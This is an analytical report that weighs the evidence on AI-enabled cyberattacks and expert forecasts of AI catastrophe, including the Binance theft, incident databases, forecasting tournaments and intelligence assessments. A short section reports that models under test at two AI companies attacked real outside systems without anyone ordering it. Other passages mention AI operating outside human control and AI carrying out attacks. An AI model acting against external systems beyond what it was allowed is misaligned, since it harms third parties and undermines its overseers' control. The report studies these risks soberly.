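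Other 2026 reports document more cases but provide less information about their consequences. The security company TrendAI analysed three campaigns with autonomous or AI-assisted attacks. One campaign used a system with 44 AI agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) links the cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Because Anthropic disrupted these operations, nobody can say how much harm they would otherwise have done.

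On 30 November, Canadian officials announced that they had detected apparently AI-enabled activity on federal networks over several weeks, according to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that some data had been compromised. The government has not named the attackers or described the data. Its cybersecurity centre said that attackers still rely on many familiar methods, but that AI speeds up their work.

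### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 was far larger than any of these. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, but North Korea denies involvement. Greig (2026) summarises the company's own investigation in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*.

In June, a Binance engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead. Binance caught this and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent an assignment that contained malicious code. Around 20 October, they spread from this engineer's computer to two others. Nine days later, they reached the tools that control the exchange's wallets and then took $6.34 billion.

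Binance and other companies froze part of the money, about $2.85 billion according to Greig and around $2.5 billion according to Roberts (2026) in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*. If Binance recovers all the frozen money, its net loss will be between $3.5 billion and $3.8 billion.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' methods. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help them reach the two other engineers' computers. He considers this the only new element. He says the rest of the attack used classic methods that didn't require an AI model, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused passwords.

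The hackers may have used a model even if they didn't need one. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said in late November that they had used AI to analyse parts of the company's source code, cutting months of work to a day. Global Rift notes that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found no public evidence that the hackers used AI tools to break in. Roberts also found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks its speed suggests that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence, because the hackers moved the stolen money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which an ordinary program can easily do.

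Without AI, this theft or a similar one would probably still have been possible. North Korean hackers used similar methods to steal $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, and Binance stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If the company had not had an internal AI tool, the hackers would have had to find another way from one computer to the next, as they had in earlier thefts. Zhao's claim is the best reason to think AI mattered more. If studying the code had taken months, Binance would have had much longer to notice the intruders. But his claim needs evidence that others can check, especially since a founder has an obvious interest in making the thieves look formidable. (He did also admit that the company could have prevented the theft, and blamed complacency.)

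### Attacks that nobody ordered

In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had acted against real computer systems outside the companies. In OpenAI's case, the target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was using AI as a weapon in these incidents, so they fall outside the MIT and Queensland survey's category for weapons and cyberattacks and fit better under "dangerous capabilities", which also covers accidents. In Lake (2026), *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, a security expert argues that companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks someone. Such a law would make people responsible for the harm without making the attack deliberate.

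### How the losses compare with $100 billion

The survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe was $100 billion. The next table includes two further cases, both with losses far below that. In January 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. That case might fall under fraud, which was a separate category in the survey. The other case is a theft from users of Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) records that the manufacturer had checked the device's software with AI, which missed the flaw that the thieves used.

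| Case | What AI did | Reported loss | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Gave the hackers a route through the victim's own tool; their use of other AI is disputed | $6.34 billion | 6.3% |
| Coldcard | Missed a flaw when the manufacturer used it to check code | Over $100 million | 0.1% |
| Arup | Imitated colleagues on a video call | About $25 million | 0.03% |
| 1,200 websites | Carried out the attack | No total | – |
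| Espionage campaign | Did most of the tactical work | Secrets rather than money | – |

The Binance hack caused the largest loss, but the evidence that AI was important is weakest there, and the hackers could probably have succeeded without it. In the cases where AI clearly carried out most of the attack, the damage is smaller or unknown. Any argument that AI already causes multi-billion-dollar attacks therefore has to rely on Binance.

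The Binance case alone would count as "severe" on the survey's scale. Reaching $100 billion would take about 16 thefts of that size, or roughly three a year for five years. Few companies hold that much money in a form that thieves can move within hours, and those that do will presumably improve their security.

Many small attacks could also add up to $100 billion, if the survey's threshold allows losses to be combined. At SaferAI's figure of $0.8 million for each successful ransomware attack on a smaller firm, that would take 125,000 successes, or 1,250 campaigns that each breached as many companies as the September one. At $5,000 per campaign, the AI would cost only $6.25 million in total. Criminals could easily afford that, so the bigger obstacles would be turning each breach into a completed attack and finding new weak targets as defenders repaired the flaws. The September case shows that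 AI can help attackers breach companies cheaply, but it provides little evidence about the later steps.

### How much of a loss is due to AI?

Harm due to AI is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity. For a single attack, we can express the idea with probabilities:

share due to AI = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁,

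where *p*₁ is the attackers' chance of success with AI and *p*₀ is their chance without it. Suppose the Binance hackers had an 80% chance with AI and would have had a 60% chance without it. A quarter of the loss, about $1.6 billion, would then be due to AI. If their chance without AI was only 10%, because Binance would have caught them while they studied its code, the share would be seven eighths, or about $5.5 billion. If they made no important use of AI, it would be zero. These probabilities are invented, but the public evidence doesn't rule out any of the three answers, although it fits a low share best.

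The calculation also depends on whether it includes failures by the defender's AI or only the attacker's use of AI. In the Coldcard case, the thieves may not have used any AI. According to the OECD's incident monitor, the defender's AI was at fault for missing a flaw, but a human reviewer might have missed it too. Few people would call a theft AI-enabled just because the defender's AI failed to prevent it. Two forecasters could give the same probability of "AI-related" losses even if one expects more attacks of the Coldcard kind and the other expects more break-ins run by AI.

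Defenders' use of AI can also contribute to attacks, because attackers can exploit the flaws it finds. The security firm Wiz used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and disclosed them on 21 October 2026. Attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands to millions within hours, according to the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, and four European countries took some government websites offline. Without AI, that wave of attacks would probably not have happened in October. But criminals might have found the same flaws later and used them before anyone could prepare a fix, so the disclosure could have reduced the total harm even if it caused some that month.

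Databases seldom go into this much detail. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, credits AI with enabling large-scale attacks in a year when thieves had stolen over $600 million in cryptocurrency. Its examples include the theft from the trading platform Drift, which Greig describes as an elaborate deception involving fake companies. AI may have helped with that deception, but the entry doesn't estimate how much. Adding the $600 million to a total for AI would assume that all these thefts depended on it. The monitor does separate harm from warnings of harm. OECD's *Five Eyes Agencies Warn of Imminent AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* classifies a joint warning from five countries' intelligence agencies as a hazard because no harm had occurred yet.

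### Why the record can mislead in both directions

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It counts published reports, which it says show "what got noticed and written up". If investigators became twice as likely to look for AI and publish what they found, the count would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The share of recorded cases in which AI did some of the attack work itself rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. This is better evidence of a real trend than the total number of cases, because a uniform increase in reporting would raise the total without changing the share. But the change could partly reflect a preference for dramatic stories, since minor uses of AI, such as correcting a hacker's email, are no longer newsworthy.

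The compilers grade the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. A statement by the AI company or the victim can be enough for a "confirmed" grade if it comes with evidence. Of the 289 attacks, 201 have only one independent publisher. That is a particular problem with AI companies' reports, because only the company can see its users' conversations. After Anthropic's September report, The National (2026) quoted an anonymous social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, but it is not evidence that the claims are false.

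Many people who describe attacks benefit from emphasising AI. Security firms sell protection against it, AI companies can draw attention to their models' capabilities, and victims may find it less embarrassing to be beaten by advanced AI than by a fake job interview. News coverage can reinforce this emphasis before investigators have reported anything. One day after the Binance theft, and four days before the company published its first findings, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) presented it as a sign of AI attacks to come. The headline of *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) states the use of AI as fact, but the article reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people.

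Other biases hide AI's role. A well-written fraudulent email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. If hackers study stolen code with an open model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of it. When they use a commercial service, the company sees only what they do with its own models, and the September attacker combined models from two developers. Victims may also not report attacks. Segal points out that an employee who ran malicious code during a fake job interview would have to admit to looking for another job to report it. So the database probably misses many attacks that used AI in ordinary ways and exaggerates AI's importance in some of the famous ones.

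Counting all attacks avoids having to detect which ones used AI, but the results for October 2026 conflict. Several companies that help victims of cyberattacks told Reuters that they had two to five times their usual number of cases. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that one of them, Sygnia, reached full capacity on 29 October. Its chief executive said it turned away as many victims in a single day as in the first half of the year. The first-half number may have been small, however, because a firm with spare capacity turns away few clients.

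Data from other security companies are less alarming. Global Rift reports that Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents, most of them minor, and no increase in serious breaches. Sophos and Huntress saw no change in the number of breaches. Each company observes its own customers, who may be better protected than the victims calling for emergency help. AI could explain Rapid7's figures if it has made attacks easier to attempt without yet making most of them more damaging. The figures could also reflect frightened companies reporting minor incidents that they used to ignore.

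## Expert panels, prediction questions and their record

Several panels have tried to forecast how much harm AI adds, which attack records can't yet show. The target dates for some of their forecasts have already passed.

### An AI-driven disaster by 2050

In the May and June 2026 survey that produced the 0.08% figure, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster: an event driven by AI that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The general public gave it 35%.

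Under these thresholds, one death counts the same as $2 billion in damage, compared with $100,000 on the scale in the survey of 272 experts. A single airliner crash could meet them, while a theft like the one from Binance would have to be about 16 times as large. The 62% forecast is therefore mostly about deaths, possibly a small number of them.

The question also covers much more than deliberate attacks. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Including military systems could make the question too easy, because one MIT and Queensland panellist attributed casualties in Ukraine to AI-enhanced drones, and anyone who counts those casualties should answer close to 100%.

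The institute's summary is ambiguous about the next five years. It says that if such an event occurs, both groups see a 50% chance of it happening by 2035. The next sentence gives a one-in-four chance by 2031 without repeating the "if". The median expert's overall probability by 2031 is about 16% (0.62 × 0.25) if the condition still applies, and 25% if it doesn't.

The conditional reading fits the other answers much better. On the unconditional reading, experts would give the event a 25% chance by 2031 and only a 31% chance (half of 62%) by 2035, although they expect AI to keep improving. The 25% and 50% also look like points on one curve. On another question, the panel gave the dates by which it thought the event had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening. The best estimate from this survey is therefore about 16% by 2031, or 18% for superforecasters, although multiplying two medians gives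 only an approximate result.

Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus have given much higher probabilities. In January 2025, their forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 80% for an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A companion question with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion later stood at 40%. That is more than twice the panel's probability, even though the companion question covers only malfunctions and has higher thresholds than the panel's question. Only 41 people, all self-selected, had answered the second question, so it is weak evidence that the panel is too optimistic.

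### The death of a tenth of humanity

For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave these probabilities:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The risk in the rapid scenario is more than twelve times as high for 2030 and roughly five times as high for 2050 and 2100, though the institute describes the difference only as roughly fivefold. Forecasters argued that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to impose safeguards.

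The panel's overall estimate would also depend on how likely each scenario is, so neither row gives it. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% probability and slow progress 80% would arrive at 0.26% by 2030. Such weights are hard to take from the panel's own answers. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one question asked what share of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid, but the published text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can be very different, because a person who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

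The experts also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Losses reported to the FBI

The panel also forecast a figure that the FBI publishes every year, the losses from internet crime that victims report to it. These reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted the following:

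| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

With rapid progress, experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion in 2031.

The experts' forecasts imply that losses will grow more slowly than they did in 2025, even with rapid AI progress. Losses rose by 26% that year, and at that rate they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. The forecasts imply yearly growth of about 14% with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. The experts may be right that growth will slow, since losses can't rise by a quarter every year indefinitely.

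The experts' forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion between the two scenarios. This is odd because the scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, and nearly half of 2026 was over when the experts answered. Perhaps they took rapid progress as a sign that criminals were already getting more out of AI than expected. Or they may have raised every figure without considering how soon faster progress could have an effect.

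Most of these losses come from fraud. According to ThreatCluster's *Cybercrime Losses Reach $20.9 Billion in 2025, Driven by Investment Scams*, fake investments cost victims about $8.65 billion, or 41% of the total. Criminals who tricked businesses into sending payments took $3.05 billion, and those who posed as technical support took $2.1 billion. People over 60 lost $7.75 billion across all categories.

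Ransomware accounted for $32.3 million, or less than 0.2% of the FBI's total, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. Actual ransomware losses are far higher, because many companies don't disclose what they pay. But even if reported ransomware losses rose a hundredfold, they would add about $3.2 billion, less than the total grew in 2025 alone. A model that can take over a company's network might therefore make ransomware much worse with little effect on the FBI's total. The total is better suited to detecting whether AI helps people deceive others, and many panellists named deepfakes and personalised messages as the main reasons they expected higher losses.

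The figure would also be the same whether the losses came from many small crimes or one disaster. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that AI companies' safety frameworks usually deal with single large events, while cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents. Even in the panel's slow scenario, cumulative reported losses from 2026 onwards would pass $100 billion early in 2029. Much of that loss would occur without AI. The $24 billion difference between the scenarios in 2031 is the closest the panel comes to estimating what AI adds, and it covers only the effect of faster progress.

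### A survey on computer worms

A survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute deals with hacking more directly. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and focus on those that destroy or lock data. They estimate that two 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that worse versions could have done around $100 billion.

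Both worms used exploits developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked a few weeks earlier. Halstead and Righetti think exploits this powerful, which let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything, are the main thing less skilled attackers lack. Lone hackers often released worms before 2005, when it was easier, so many people would probably do so again if AI removed this obstacle.

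In a survey in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a worm would do at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. They first assumed that AI stopped improving. They then assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop exploits for such a worm within three months, and that anyone could download the models without safeguards. The median expert's probability rose about 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold to 15%.

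The experts therefore started at about 12% and the superforecasters at about 5%. There was one worm of this size between 2009 and 2025, or about 6% a year, which is close to the superforecasters' starting point and about half the experts'.

Estimates of the damage depended heavily on the form of the question. Halstead and Righetti used the experts' probability of a $10 billion worm to calculate an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year without better AI. They also had participants divide their probability among ranges of total damage, which gave about $15 billion for the median expert. They consider the higher figure implausible because worms have done only about $1 billion in damage a year on average.

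Much of the problem comes from the top of the scale. The median expert gave a 0.095% probability to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If we use the middle of that range, this probability alone adds about $5 billion a year to expected damage, five times the historical average for all such worms. Few people can say whether they believe 0.095% or 0.01%, but the choice changes the total by billions of dollars.

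Nobody will be able to score either set of forecasts for 2026, because AI did not stop improving and no study has found that it gives moderately skilled hackers the ability described. The median expert expected AI to give them that ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates for each group). Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative. They can't rule out that a model at the level of Claude Mythos would meet the condition if anyone could download it without safeguards. Such a model may be available soon if open models keep up their recent pace.

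### Two questions that resolved "no"

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. Even a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as significant disruption, and a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" would count as evidence of AI. The question resolved "no". The 67 forecasters' final combined probability was 4%, but that figure dates from just before the deadline, when an attack had almost no time left to happen, so it is not a fair test of how well they could forecast six months ahead.

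The same question with a later deadline might have been hard to resolve, even among people who agreed on the facts. The Binance theft, which the FBI blames on a state group, came four months after the question closed. The judges would have had to decide whether a cryptocurrency exchange is critical infrastructure in a G20 country, and whether headlines about AI outweighed doubts about its role in the theft.

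On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) set a higher threshold. They asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this about a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

Precise wording makes such questions easier to score, but it can exclude events close to what people had in mind. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because both models had already been released.

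### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a longer record. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. Experts put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at about 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%.

Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, including eight graduate students, and that only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. The experts' 3% probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens is the median of those seven answers. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, whose members are probably more worried than most biologists.

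The participants' written reasons explain why many forecasts were low. For a natural epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, teams usually began with a historical rate of around 0.3% a year and adjusted it for modern medicine. For biological weapons, most teams counted only confirmed successes. There were none for most of the questions, so they had to judge how hard it is to make a dangerous pathogen and why anyone would choose one. Many thought attackers would prefer weapons they could aim.

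The experts' higher estimate for engineered pathogens doesn't fit their other answers very well. Their estimates for laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, the obvious ways for such a catastrophe to start, were fairly similar to the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimate with these routes. Or the experts may have had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

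By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The biggest surprises were about AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
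| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and one in 500 by the experts'. That would be very strong evidence in the experts' favour. But the outcomes had a common cause, since language models improved faster than expected at almost everything, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

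Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected more change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

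Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. This is a reason to take the trend projection of $84 billion in FBI-reported losses at least as seriously as the panel's lower figures.

### Test scores and real effects

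Forecasters have continued to underrate what AI can do on tests. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, a year after the forecasts appeared.

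In a separate survey, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, forecast AI progress during 2025. They were more worried about AI than most experts and expected faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that their forecasts were nearly right for several tests of mathematics and AI research but much less accurate for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. They expected the best Cybench score to rise from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82% by Epoch AI's count. AI World's figure for late 2025 was only about 55%, perhaps because it covers different models or test conditions. Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

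The same people gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for CBRN weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025. OpenAI did so as a precaution, so Epoch AI goes too far in taking this as a sign that the forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. They may have judged the models correctly but underestimated how cautious OpenAI would be.

In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected about five times as many people to succeed with AI as actually did. Forecasts can't be corrected simply by raising predicted test scores and lowering predicted practical effects, because forecasters sometimes underestimate practical effects too. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

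### Why quiet years say little about catastrophes

Suppose all 38 resolved questions in the tournament had been about rare disasters, and none of the disasters had happened. A forecaster who gave each disaster a 1% chance would have put the probability of that result at 68%, and one who gave each a 3% chance would have put it at 31%. The result would favour the first forecaster by only about two to one, although the second thought disasters were three times as likely. The RAND and Metaculus questions are only two such cases.

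The calculation also assumes that the disasters are independent. But AI-enabled attacks may all become likely at about the same time, once models or the people using them reach a certain level of skill. In that case, years without a disaster are mostly evidence about the models available then. The Metaculus question closed before any model could complete a realistic attack on a test network, and the RAND question closed before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

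Rare events also distort comparisons between forecasters. Always predicting no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. A forecaster who gives every disaster a probability of zero gets a perfect score on those questions until one happens.

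## Judgements of security practitioners and intelligence agencies

Forecasting panels work mostly from published information. Intelligence analysts, military officers and government security staff may also know about plots and break-ins that never became public. But they usually give rankings or use words such as "likely", which are harder to compare than numerical probabilities.

### A survey of 111 practitioners

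*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The institute recruited them through its professional networks, and 85% already worked on the risks or opportunities of AI, so they probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. One of them, Bridget Williams, is also the first author of the epidemic forecast by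 46 experts.

When the institute asked respondents to name the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Respondents with relevant expertise could also answer more detailed questions in optional sections.

Forty-two people answered the section on cybersecurity. Of these, 57% expected AI to favour attackers over defenders, although 88% expected it to improve defence significantly. Both can be true if attackers gain more or sooner. Fifty-two per cent gave a "critical risk" rating to AI that finds flaws and turns them into attacks, compared with 35% for AI that helps attackers deceive people. Most expected AI to make old methods faster and cheaper to use rather than to produce new kinds of attack. One wrote that AI systems would be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most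 organizations".

Of the 42 respondents, 24 (57%) expected attackers to benefit more. Even if the 42 were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 42% to 71%, so the result doesn't establish that most practitioners hold this view. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the 42 as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only about 18 of all 111 respondents named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise.

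Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Of these, 33% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years, but each group is only eight or nine people. Most (64%) were very or extremely concerned that AI makes it harder to separate peaceful from harmful uses of biology, compared with 41% for chemistry. Respondents disagreed about whether AI's ability to design pathogens leads to real attacks, and one considered it far less important than the ability to grow, store and spread a pathogen. They also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes are the main threat, a question that uplift trials with novices can't settle.

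The 42 people who answered the nuclear section mostly feared mistakes. When choosing their top three risks, 62% included wrong or ambiguous advice from AI, and 62% included automation bias under time pressure, the tendency to trust a machine too readily when time is short. In written answers, they described a false warning during a crisis leading to an accidental launch. Half were concerned about putting AI into the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons, while 21% saw it as positive.

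The published questions are about existing arsenals, so these answers provide little evidence about whether AI could help someone build a nuclear bomb. A war that began with a false warning could kill millions, but it wouldn't fit the weapons and cyberattacks category in the MIT and Queensland survey, which covers only cases where a person uses the AI as a weapon.

### Shares of experts and probabilities of events

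Thirty-three percent of the experts surveyed think AI already meaningfully raises bioweapon risk. This does not mean that the probability of an attack is 33%, or that the risk has risen by 33%. The question didn't define "meaningfully", so respondents could agree whether they thought the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

A larger share of one panel than of another can agree that AI increases the risk of an attack, even though the first panel's average estimate of that risk is lower. Suppose everyone on one panel thinks AI has raised the yearly probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. All of them might agree that AI increases the risk. On a second panel, a third of the members think AI has raised it from 0.1% to 10%, and the rest think it is still 0.1%. Only a third agree that AI increases the risk, but the second panel's average estimate is 3.4%, 17 times the first panel's.

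The practitioners did give some probabilities, though not for attacks. Their median probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was also 33%. The survey's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, wrongly presents this median as a share of respondents ("33% expected that scenario"). Because the median was 33% and a quarter of respondents answered at least 75%, between a quarter and a half of them must have thought the scenario more likely than not.

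The web page also reports that 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% probability to AI causing a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths by 2050. The median estimate was therefore below 5%. In another widely quoted result, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. This group can include people who think the risk is low, such as someone who puts it at 0.5% but would accept only 0.1%.

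### What "unlikely" means in a British assessment

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, does express probabilities, but in words. British intelligence analysts use a common scale, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
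| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The government prefers words because a figure such as 55% would seem too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. It also has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, so that readers know how sound the evidence is and how easily the judgement might change. The NCSC's assessments of AI to 2025 and to 2027 use the scale but give no confidence ratings.

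Terms such as "unlikely" are easy to misread, since events given that label should happen about three times in ten, which is too often to ignore. The scale is also of little use for catastrophes, because forecasts of 0.08%, 0.3% and 1.5% would all count as a "remote chance", although the highest is about 19 times the lowest. The 21% from the survey of 272 experts falls in the gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely".

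The exact terms of a judgement can also get lost when people repeat it. According to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June 2026 that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI against known flaws in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. When the agency repeated its warning in November, the headline of *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) used only "likely", one step down the scale. The headline of the agency's announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, gave no probability and described the country as "facing" such attacks within two years.

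Even in its exact form, this judgement doesn't indicate how much damage to expect. It would come true if one attacker used AI against one old flaw at one water company, even if nobody lost their water supply.

### How the NCSC's judgements have held up

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The NCSC handled 430 incidents in the year covered by its 2024 review, up from 371 the year before. The total was almost unchanged the next year, at 429, but "nationally significant" incidents more than doubled, from 89 to 204, according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*. In April 2026, the rate of serious incidents was still roughly four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents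 a week* (2026).

These figures fit the prediction about impact better than the one about volume, but they can't confirm either, because both predictions were about the effect of AI. Foreign governments were behind most of the serious incidents by April 2026, and they may have attacked more for political reasons. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". By that standard, it could count almost any year of worse attacks as confirming its forecast, even if AI wasn't the cause.

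In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish were "unlikely" to be developed by 2027. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved the much harder Zero Energy.

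The event the NCSC judged unlikely has happened if the agency meant what AI systems would be able to do, but this is less clear if it meant advanced attacks on real victims. The September 2026 attack on 1,200 websites needed no human help after its launch, but it may not count as advanced. The 2025 espionage campaign probably counts as advanced, but people still approved its main steps.

One such miss is weak evidence against a probability of about 30%, because it favours a forecaster who had said 70% by only about 2.3 to one. The NCSC's next sentence, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", is harder to defend now because it contained no probability word.

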